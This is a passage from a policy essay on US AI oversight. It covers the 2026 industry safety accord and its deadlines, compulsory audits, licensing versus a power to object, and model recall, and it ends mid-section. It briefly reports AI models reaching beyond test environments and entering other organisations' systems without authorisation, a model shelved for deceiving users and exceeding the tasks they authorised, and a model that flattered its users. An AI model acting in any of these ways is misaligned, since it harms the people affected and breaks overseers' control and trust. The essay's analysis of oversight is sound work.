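On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies that had signed the accord agreed on dates for implementing it. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon had made the voluntary commitments of 2023 but did not sign the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a statement the White House posted on social media. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum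 internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

The deadline is not binding. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. So a company without an auditor on 1 January will face no announced penalty.

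The Federal Trade Commission could conceivably treat a broken promise to hire an auditor by a given day as deception, because such a promise is much more definite than most of the 2023 pledges. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the commission in 2025, is a vice chair of the SI Force. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission. A company that annoys the White House may have more to fear from officials' other powers, as Anthropic found in June, than from a lawsuit over an auditor.

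Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would check. No date has been set for finishing an audit. Each company writes its own standards, chooses its auditor and receives the report through its own board. The board committee resembles the one that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, but that act also limits consulting by auditors and requires inspections of them, and the accord apparently does neither.

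The deadline may change very little for two of the six signatories. Anthropic's October announcement describes the pledge as one to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so Anthropic could reasonably count METR, and OpenAI could likewise count its four groups. Any signatory without such an arrangement has more to do to meet the deadline.

The signatories wrote in the accord that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The full name of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) already includes "Independent Evaluation".

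### Whether audits should be compulsory

Opponents of mandatory audits can point out that there is no settled standard, so a compulsory audit might produce expensive paperwork and a certificate that means little. Few people can do the work, too. METR is now embedded in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if every developer had to hire an auditor at once, they would compete for the same few organisations. Trump made this point more roughly after the September meeting, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex.

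The usual reply is that demand for audits creates both the standards and the auditors, and the history of accounting gives this some support. US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits of listed companies, but the accountants' professional body began issuing its formal series of accounting bulletins only in 1939. Few people write standards for audits that nobody has to buy, so lawmakers might have waited a long time if they had waited for complete standards.

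However, demand for audits also attracts bad auditors. A company that wants a clean report by a deadline will look for a cheap, agreeable auditor, and a new firm may oblige. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists credible oversight of auditors as a condition for success, alongside rapid growth in their numbers. Accounting had compulsory audits for decades but got a federal board to inspect its auditors only after Enron. It would be foolish to wait for a similar scandal before overseeing AI auditors.

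Leaks are a more practical worry, as they are with government testing. A group that audits two rivals holds secrets from both. Six auditors add little risk to a company with thousands of employees if they work on its premises and computers. The risk grows if they take notes back to a small nonprofit that can't afford the same protection. The law could set security requirements for auditors as well as developers, though this would raise costs and keep some good small groups out.

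The objections are stronger against some checks than others, so a law could start with the checks where they are weakest. Firms have audited computer security against established standards for years, and an ordinary auditor with the right access can check whether Alder sold the version it tested or followed its own approval rules. Only a few specialist groups can judge whether Heron might deceive its makers, and they may disagree. Congress could require the routine checks now, fund public research on the rest, and set a date to review whether the specialists agree on enough to justify a wider audit.

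## Deciding whether a model may be released: licences, agreements and company choice

Suppose the tests show that Heron gives real help with a pathogen, and an auditor confirms that Alder ran them properly. Someone still has to decide whether Heron goes on sale. In July 2023 that decision was Alder's alone. Bengio and Russell wanted a government agency to make it instead, and for a few weeks that autumn it looked as though the Senate might try to make that change.

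### Who decides, and what happens if officials do nothing

The simplest arrangement leaves the decision with the developer, which knows its model best and can act within hours. A law can also require the developer to tell the government what it has found, but still let it decide whether to release the model. A stronger law would make the developer wait while officials consider whether to object. Under a licence, the developer cannot release the model until officials approve.

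| Who decides | If officials do nothing | Who has to make the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Heron goes on sale | Nobody | US practice in July 2023 |
| The developer, after notice to government | Heron goes on sale once Alder has reported | Nobody, though Alder must disclose what it knows | Biden's reporting rules, now revoked |
| A regulator that can object | Heron goes on sale when the waiting period ends | The regulator | US review of large mergers |
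| A regulator whose approval is required | Heron stays off the market | Alder | New medicines in the US since 1962 |

American drug law shows how a power to object differs from a licence, although in both cases an official studies the evidence before the product goes on sale. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was weak but could not prove that the drug was dangerous. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Then doctors in Europe and Australia found that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

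Thalidomide stayed off the American market in those years only because one reviewer was stubborn. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling a new drug.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, six weeks after the hearing, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced an outline for a licensing law. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable protections from AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, has the full five-paragraph text under the title *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

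The first paragraph proposes an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with it if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

Under that wording, Alder would have to maintain a testing programme, but Heron would not have to pass any test. It is also unclear whether Alder would need one licence for the company or a new one for each model. If the licence covers the company, the oversight body would approve Alder once, and Alder could then release Heron without asking again.

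The same paragraph gives the body authority to audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, that covers applicants but not companies that already have a licence, though the senators are very unlikely to have meant to exempt those companies. The body would cooperate with other enforcers, perhaps including state attorneys general, and its staff would have to follow strict rules on conflicts of interest.

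The two senators wanted both the oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue AI companies when their models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognised harm. The text would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI, as their bill of that summer would have done. It also calls for direct bans on some existing abuses, including sexual deepfakes of real people and election interference. Liability affects release indirectly. If Alder expects to pay for the damage Heron does, it has a reason to hold Heron back. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so this deterrent is weakest for the largest disasters.

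Under the export paragraph, the US government would use sanctions and export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The senators did not explain how this would apply to open-weight models. Publishing Heron's weights would make them available in every country at once, so a strict export rule might effectively ban publishing them.

Under the transparency paragraph, developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate models, and users would be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The oversight body would run a public database of models and of serious incidents.

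The framework's final paragraph, on consumers and children, calls for "safety brakes" on AI in high-risk situations. People would learn when AI is making a decision about them and could ask a human to review it. These brakes are milder than the shutdown mechanism Russell had wanted at the hearing.

Much of the framework came from the hearings. Altman had backed licences in May, and Bengio and Russell backed them in July. Bengio had also asked for independent audits. The duty to report incidents matches the one Blumenthal proposed to the three witnesses, and the export limits match Hawley's concern about China. But the framework omits recall, although Russell had named it as one of his two priorities and Amodei had agreed to it. The oversight body could presumably have revoked a licence, but the text does not mention this or specify what would then happen to a model already on sale.

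### Why no licensing statute followed

Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023. The two senators produced no licensing bill that year and did not introduce a bill on testing frontier models until September 2025.

Part of the explanation is probably that the outline left out the hardest decisions. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, pointed out that lawmakers would first have to define the key elements of a licensing system. CSET was not opposed to licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to license AI software. Someone still had to decide which models were "sophisticated", what evidence an applicant must provide, and when the oversight body should refuse a licence. In 2023 the tests that might have supported those decisions barely existed.

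The framework also combined licensing with other disputed measures, including a private right to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* warned that this right could lead to many lawsuits against AI companies. A company that would accept licensing therefore still had a good reason to oppose the whole framework.

The senators did not control the Senate's agenda either. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, was running a separate series of closed forums on AI, and the plan he and three colleagues published in May 2024 did not propose licences. Biden's executive order, issued seven weeks after the framework, may also have made a statute seem less urgent. By 2025 the White House opposed new federal restrictions on AI developers.

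### What a licence would add

On the day of the July hearing, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published his own demands in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023). He wanted licences for deploying powerful systems, "contingent upon developers proving their systems are safe, secure, and ethical". He also wanted the government to be able to halt the development of anything more powerful than GPT-4.

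A licence and a power to object lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with AI models. The decision then depends on who has to prove their case.

Suppose officials review ten models. Tests clear six and leave four in doubt. One of the four is dangerous, but nobody can tell which. Officials who can only object have no good case against any of them, so all four go on sale. Under a licence, all four stay off the market until their developers produce better evidence. The licence prevents one dangerous release and delays three harmless models. More generally, if p is the chance that a doubtful model is dangerous, the licence is the better rule when

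p × harm of a dangerous release > (1 − p) × cost of holding back a harmless model

If p is one in four, the harm has to be more than three times the cost of the delay, and if p is one in a hundred, more than 99 times. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily meet either condition. One that sometimes writes a misleading advertisement would meet neither, and ordinary consumer law can deal with it after the sale.

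This is a good argument for licensing a small number of models with potentially catastrophic abilities, but not for the broad scope of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Aguirre's standard is also too demanding. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, and people disagree about what would make one ethical, so a regulator that applied the standard literally would have to refuse every application. A workable licence would need a narrower standard, such as evidence that the model gives no meaningful help with a pathogen even when skilled people try to bypass its safeguards.

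### The objections and the replies

Blumenthal raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The risk is greater for AI than for most industries because the regulator would hire from the same few companies it licenses. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules offer some protection, as does the right of citizens, and perhaps state attorneys general, to sue even if the regulator does nothing.

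Leaving the decision to informal contacts with the White House also risks capture. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million. These donations don't show that anyone received a favour, but a licensing body would have to give reasons that a court could review, which a president's advisers usually don't have to do.

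Licences can also protect incumbents. Alder can afford lawyers and a testing department, while a new rival may run out of money before its application succeeds. Hawley had already told the witnesses he feared that two or three corporations would control AI. Suspicion is also natural when an industry's leaders ask for rules. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier models, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described.

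The usual reply is to require licences only above a high threshold. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can pay for an application, and smaller developers would not need one. This works fairly well if only expensive models are dangerous, but distillation weakens it because it can transfer some of an expensive model's abilities to one that is cheaper to train.

Small companies can suffer without licences too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy that the August testing framework was secret. With a published licensing standard, they would at least know what they had to do.

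Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint, because a company that can't see who is using its model would find it difficult to meet a licence requirement to monitor the model and report incidents. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. He gathered support from Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for a letter on the subject, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that wide access protects against a handful of companies and governments controlling the technology.

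Neither Huang nor Amodei is a neutral judge, because Huang sells chips to people who run open models and Amodei, who called that same week for mandatory safety testing, sells access to closed ones. Nobody can take back published weights, which is a reason to check them before release. Most open models are well below the frontier, so a licence required only for models with the most dangerous abilities would not affect them. Amodei did not ask for a blanket ban on open models.

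Licensing is harder to apply to foreign models. A Chinese company can publish its model's weights without an American licence, and Americans can download them. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed models, which would keep most businesses from using them, but it could do little to stop a criminal from running a private copy. A licence could therefore restrict American open-weight developers while people still had access to an equally dangerous model from abroad. Advocates of licensing don't have a complete answer to this unless other governments adopt similar rules.

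Trump himself objects to delay. He cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May 2026 because he disliked an earlier draft of the order on frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that he opposed "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China.

Slow licensing would certainly do harm. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review an ordinary new medicine in about ten months, which is longer than the eight-month lead that CAISI measured between American and Chinese models. An AI regulator would need to decide in weeks. Congress could set a deadline, but it would also have to choose what happens when the deadline passes. If the model may then go on sale, the regulator has only a power to object, and officials who are short of staff will let through the cases they have not had time to read. If the model must wait, the developer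 is held up by the government's slowness. Charging applicants enough to hire more reviewers would help with both problems, as fees from drug companies have since 1992.

The last objection comes from the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, though the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

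The government could answer that people read source code to learn ideas, but nobody reads a trillion weights. Courts also let the government regulate what software does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over Character.AI's chatbot, declined to treat its output as speech. How the Supreme Court would rule is uncertain. Requiring a licence to sell access to Heron would probably be easier to defend than requiring one to publish its weights. Either requirement would need clear criteria and prompt decisions, because courts dislike laws that give officials unlimited discretion over speech.

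### The order and the accord of 29 September 2026

By the end of 2026, the United States had mostly promises. On 29 September, Trump signed two documents on AI. One was an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence", a term he also called on Congress to write into law, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The renaming gave no agency power over releases.

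The industry accord is more relevant. Trump signed it with Elon Musk for xAI, Brockman for OpenAI, and the chief executives of four other companies: Amodei of Anthropic, Huang of Nvidia, Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, whose title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then sets out what it calls four layers of controls and audits:

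- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
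- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Half of the signatories had already had the kind of incident that the clause on hacking was meant to prevent, which is clearly why it was included. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

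The accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect, its treatment of biology. In 2023 the companies promised to give the subject little more than attention. In the accord they promised controls, people to check them, and reports of the results to directors. But none of the accord's four layers covers the decision to release a model. If Alder had signed and then found a serious fault in Heron, it would have been promising to fix the fault promptly, but not to keep Heron off the market until the fault was fixed.

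The accord also sets no maximum level of danger for models. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, Mascellino reports, so they will write the standards meant to restrain them. The accord creates no legal duties and has no enforcement mechanism, and the deadlines that the SI Force announced in December added no penalties.

The people who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interpreted as declaring the job done. Trump compared the document to a constitution, but also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The Straits Times cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not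 done enough to prevent serious harm.

### OpenAI stops its own release

On 28 September 2026, the day before the signing, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. This was roughly what the accord's supporters hoped companies would do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

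This is real evidence for self-regulation. OpenAI had a nearly finished flagship model and strong competitors, and no official is known to have ordered it to stop, but it changed course because of standards it had set in advance. Many critics of the industry would have predicted that OpenAI would give in to commercial pressure. The case also shows that alignment tests, despite their weaknesses, can find a problem serious enough to stop a launch.

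It is still a fairly easy case, because an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and business customers would soon have complained. OpenAI's commercial interest therefore matched the public's interest in safety. The two would diverge more for a model that served its customers perfectly but also helped a few of them design a pathogen, since most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought anything from OpenAI.

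OpenAI also gave up little. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it went without a new flagship for between two and seven weeks. This does not show whether it would accept a year's delay while a rival took its customers. In November the company wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, which suggests that it expects more such delays.

Outsiders also can't tell how often a company decides the other way. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. If it had decided that a slightly better score was good enough, the public might never have heard of the problem. Within a day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored security warnings. So in a single year the company apparently took one warning seriously and ignored another. Some people in the industry don't want to depend on such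 decisions. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed a petition to the federal government, which Axios summarised as a call to "build the brake".

### Whether the government now approves releases

On paper, then, the developer decides whether to release a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who write for Transformer, suggest in *The strongest AI bills yet* that practice is different. They describe a new Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", but they make the remark in passing and give no evidence for it there.

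Some evidence supports that view. According to Axios, the federal government restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice in the five weeks before mid-July 2026. After that, a large American company would be foolish to release a model over the administration's known objection. If Alder gives officials Heron for 30 days and waits for a favourable signal before launching, an observer could reasonably call that approval.

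But the written rules do not require a licence. The June order only invites developers to share their models, and the White House contrasted it with what it called Biden's top-down approach, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order also forbids agencies to require preclearance. Open-weight models were exempt from the tests as of August. One of the summer's interventions took two Anthropic models offline after they had gone on sale, which also suggests there was no approval system, because officials who had to approve every release would have raised their concerns earlier.

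The clearest sign of a licence would be a finished model kept off the market because officials had not yet answered. No such case from the months after July appears to be public, and GPT-6.1 Astra, the best-known model to miss its launch that autumn, did so because its maker decided to hold it back. This evidence is limited because the framework is secret, and outsiders could not easily tell a company quietly waiting for permission from one still working on its model.

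Transformer's description therefore seems too strong. The current system is closer to a power to object, which officials have used against a few large companies and could use again. Such a power is tolerable in merger review because companies know what to file, how long to wait and which court will hear the dispute. The current system lacks most of these safeguards. Alder could release Heron tomorrow if no official objected, but it has no published standard for predicting whether one will.

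## Withdrawing a model after release: what recall requires and what US law provides

Once Heron is on sale, a fault in it can hurt both its users and people who don't use it. Amodei warned the subcommittee that an unsafe model would probably pass testing at least once, "and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he thought it common sense to have a way to recall or modify a model after such a mistake. Russell wanted a much harsher kind of recall and expected it to change how the whole industry spent its money.

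### Russell's proposal

In his written testimony, Russell described behaviour that should take an AI system off the market:

- copying itself;
- breaking into other computers;
- giving guidance on making biological or chemical weapons;
- defaming a real person;
- revealing proprietary or secret information from its training data, a rule he suggested more tentatively than the others.

Russell wanted the withdrawal to be immediate, possibly with a fine. At the hearing he added that before the system could return, the company must demonstrate that it "will never do that again". In December he repeated the idea to a Senate forum on AI risk in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023). He now called the limits "red lines", narrowed the rule on secrets to classified information relevant to national security, and asked developers for proofs that their systems would not cross them.

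Russell's main argument for recall was that it would make AI companies spend their own money on safety. He told Blumenthal that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build general AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. (His written testimony gave a lower figure, $20 billion for the first three months of 2023.) He looked to the companies because no government agency could match such sums. A company whose product is off the market until it can rule out a repeat of the problem may go bankrupt. Russell argued that, to avoid this, a company would spend the money needed to understand how its systems work, or to redesign them until it did.

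The incentive would be real. Suppose a recall would cost Alder $3 billion in lost sales, and a research programme would cut the chance of a recall from 20 per cent to 10. The programme is then worth up to

(0.20 − 0.10) × $3 billion = $300 million

to Alder, which is 30 times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. But Alder would gain just as much from anything else that cut the chance of a recall by the same amount, including lobbying, or not looking very hard for faults. And the more a company stands to lose from reporting a failure, the more it will be tempted to keep quiet, so a recall law would also have to punish concealment severely.

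### Whether a developer could earn its way back

Taken literally, Russell's condition for return is one that no developer of a current model can meet, because tests only sample a model's answers. Suppose that after repairs Heron still invents a criminal record for a real person once in every ten million answers. Alder tests it on a million varied questions. The chance of a clean result is

(1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90

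so nine times out of ten, Alder could submit a spotless record. If Heron gives 100 million answers a day, it would then break the rule about ten times a day, probably starting within a few hours of its return.

Russell prefers mathematical proofs, which would avoid the sampling problem. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the model must not do, and nobody can write "defames a real person" as a formula. Proving that a model with a trillion weights never does so would be harder still. Russell wrote that nobody yet knew how to design such systems to a template with guaranteed safety properties, and he called the existing methods of controlling their behavior "highly porous".

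The rules against hacking and self-copying are easier to satisfy, because Alder can control Heron's surroundings. If the computers that run Heron can't send large files out, Heron can't copy its weights elsewhere. Engineers can inspect this barrier and try to break it before they rely on it. The barrier gets weaker as customers let Heron browse the internet and run programs for them, since each permission opens a way out.

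Recall would also be out of proportion to many breaches. Russell mentioned an American radio host who was suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user about errors. Russell's rule would have withdrawn ChatGPT from all its users because of that answer.

Russell expected developers to object that language models have no notion of truth, and he told the senators that this was no excuse. If a provider can't show that its system meets the safety criteria, he wrote, "so be it". This position is consistent but would be very hard to enforce. Every large chatbot of 2023 produced false claims about people, so officials would have had to either close the whole industry, which Congress would never have accepted, or choose which company to punish, which invites favouritism.

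The penalty fits the weapons rule much better. If Heron gives usable pathogen instructions, stopping it is worth even a few weeks of lost sales. The condition for return could be narrower too. Alder might have to find the cause, fix it, and then give skilled outsiders a fixed time to reproduce the fault or anything close to it. Car law similarly requires a maker to repair faulty brakes, but not to prove that the car will never crash.

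### How recall works for cars and medical devices

The main rules for cars are in the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. A maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must tell the Secretary of Transportation and the cars' owners. If the maker does nothing, the Secretary can open a case, normally through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For medical devices, the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* gives similar powers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who acts through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

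The table follows a compulsory recall from start to finish. The fines for carmakers come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*.

| Step | Motor vehicles | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defect related to safety, or a breach of a federal safety standard | A reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health |
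| First official act | An initial decision, which the Secretary publishes and sends to the maker with the evidence | An order to stop distribution at once and tell health professionals to stop using the device |
| Maker's chance to answer | Before the final decision | At an informal hearing within 10 days after the order |
| Final order | Notify owners and fix the fault free of charge | Recall the device on a set timetable and report progress |
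| Remedy | Repair, replacement, or a refund less depreciation, as the maker chooses | Withdrawal; a separate procedure covers repair, replacement or refund |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to $27,874 per vehicle, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for related violations | Fines, seizure of the devices, a court injunction or prosecution |

The two laws differ most in when the manufacturer can argue its case. A carmaker does so before the government decides, while the maker of a dangerous device must stop selling it first. If the evidence is too weak to support the device order, the Secretary must cancel it.

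Carmakers can also fight the order in court. While the case is pending, the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce* lets the Secretary make the company tell owners that the government has found a defect and that the company disputes it.

A car recall usually means a repair. Under the U.S. Code, if the maker doesn't repair the car properly within a reasonable time, presumed to be 60 days at most, it owes the owner a replacement or a refund. Dealers who know of the defect may not deliver an affected new car until it is fixed, and rental companies normally have 24 hours to stop renting affected cars. Some recalls now require only a software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because of problems with Autopilot and fixed them by sending out an update.

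Blumenthal, who knew the problem from his years as Connecticut's attorney general, told the witnesses that many consumers "didn't do anything about it" even after a recall, and that a recall needs a "cop on the beat" behind it. The highway safety agency must publish the percentage of cars fixed in each recall, which at least shows how serious the problem is.

A recall power can also go unused. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all carried out voluntarily by the makers. According to ProPublica, the FDA has forced a device recall only four times, most recently in 1992. ProPublica also reports that Blumenthal was one of two senators who asked for the GAO's investigation.

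This could be a sign of success, since makers who know that the FDA can force a recall may prefer to act voluntarily. But the GAO found that the FDA had too few staff for the work, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency avoids compulsory recalls because they take many steps and a lot of time. Both explanations are probably partly right. Even a slow power to compel recalls can push a careful company to act, but a stubborn company can refuse and expect the FDA not to use it.

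### What an AI recall law would need

Congress could borrow most of these rules for AI. Under the trigger used for devices, officials would act when they found a reasonable probability that a model would contribute to deaths or serious harm. For a smaller fault, such as a false statement about a person, they would only order a fix by a deadline. Car law already allows such judgements, because the Secretary can exempt a maker from recalling cars with an inconsequential defect.

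As in device law, the order to stop should also come before the hearing. Someone who finds a way past Heron's safeguards can post it online within minutes, so an order that had to wait for a hearing could come too late to protect people. Alder would stop the dangerous use at once and get its hearing within days. Officials would have to lift the order if they turned out to be wrong, and a court could review their reasons.

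Defining the product to be recalled is harder for an AI model than for a car. A carmaker can list the affected cars by serial number. Alder may sell Heron in a fast version, a cheap distilled version, and versions that customers have trained further. A recall of "Heron" alone might miss most of these, and Alder could change one weight and call the result a new model. A safer order would cover every version in which testers can reproduce the fault.

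Officials need their own testers to do that reproducing. They can use companies' incident reports to decide where to look, but without testers they would have to trust either Alder or whoever complained. CAISI has the right skills, though it would need more people and a legal right of access to the model.

Per-unit fines like those for vehicles make little sense for an AI model that exists in one place and serves everybody. Even for cars the fines are modest, since a maker reaches the $139 million maximum after about 5,000 vehicles. A company with billions in revenue could regard that as the price of staying on the market, so an AI law would need a fine that grows with revenue and with each day the company refuses to withdraw the model.

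### Hosted models and the customers who depend on them

Alder can withdraw a hosted model more thoroughly than a carmaker can withdraw a car. It stops answering requests, cancels customers' access keys, and tells any cloud companies that also run Heron to do the same. Customers don't have to return anything, so Blumenthal's problem with careless consumers does not arise. Alder should keep a guarded copy of the weights, because investigators will need it to find the fault.

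But a complete withdrawal can do harm. By the time officials act, a hospital may be using Heron to summarise patients' records and a bank may be using it to detect fraud, and both would lose it at once. Customers object even when less is at stake. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

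Device law sensibly bars the Secretary from ordering a recall from hospitals if taking the device away would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. An AI law could similarly let vetted customers keep Heron for a few weeks under closer monitoring. Officials could also order a narrower remedy, such as blocking all questions about pathogens while the rest of the service continues. This would inconvenience some biologists, but hospitals could keep working. Amodei's wording, which includes "modifying" a model, would allow this kind of remedy, but Russell's would not.

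Alder could also roll back to an older version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. The company restored the previous version within days, which worked because the update had caused the fault.

Switching users to an older model would work less well if the fault is a way of phrasing questions that gets past Heron's safeguards, because the same trick often works on a company's older models too. An older model with the same fault would be safe only if it lacked the knowledge to help with a pathogen, so somebody should test it for the fault before millions of people switch to it. Customers would also need to check their own software, since software tuned to one version's behavior may malfunction with another. Those who use AI for anything important would be wise to keep a second model, preferably another company's,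 ready to take over.

### Open-weight models

No recall order can bring back weights that people have already downloaded. In 2023 the first version of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and people kept sharing it even after Meta asked websites to take it down.

Russell accepted in his December statement that a recall of an open model would have to apply to every copy. Each copy would therefore have to register itself and contain code that a regulator could use to shut it down. This seems unlikely to work, because a file of weights is a list of numbers that does nothing until another program runs it. Anyone can write or alter that program, so a criminal would leave out the registration and shutdown code. Russell said in the same statement that it is "trivially easy" to remove the safeguards from open models, and people who can do that could also remove his code. A shutdown signal that worked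 on every copy would also be a target for hackers, because anyone who stole it could shut down every honest user's copy at once.

In July Russell had been more pessimistic, writing that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible". He hoped that hardware would offer a solution, since only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips. New computers could be built to run only programs with an approved signature or, better, a proof of safety that the chip could check. That might work eventually, but Russell called the switch a huge undertaking for governments, industry and users, and it would not affect the powerful chips people already own.

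A recall order could still limit the use of an open model. It could require the developer to take down its download page and could forbid other websites to distribute the weights, much as car dealers may not deliver a defective car. Combined with a ban on cloud hosting, this would keep most businesses and merely curious people from using the model, but it would not stop an attacker with a private copy.

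### The nearest powers in US law

No federal statute lets an official recall an AI model for being dangerous. Several existing powers come fairly close, and a determined government might interpret one of them broadly enough to order a recall.

The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to destroy face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for five years and to delete its models, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The Rite Aid case is the closer precedent for a recall, because the commission objected to what the system did to people as well as to where the data came from.

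But both companies settled. If a company refused, the commission would have to prove that the company deceived people or caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Alder could answer that Heron benefits millions of people and that nobody has yet used it to make a pathogen. The commission can ask a judge for an emergency order, but it has no staff of its own to test models' knowledge of biology. Its willingness to act also changes with the administration. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews.

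The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of dangerous household goods. Its statute covers "articles" sold to consumers, and it seems unsettled whether a program running in a remote data centre counts as one.

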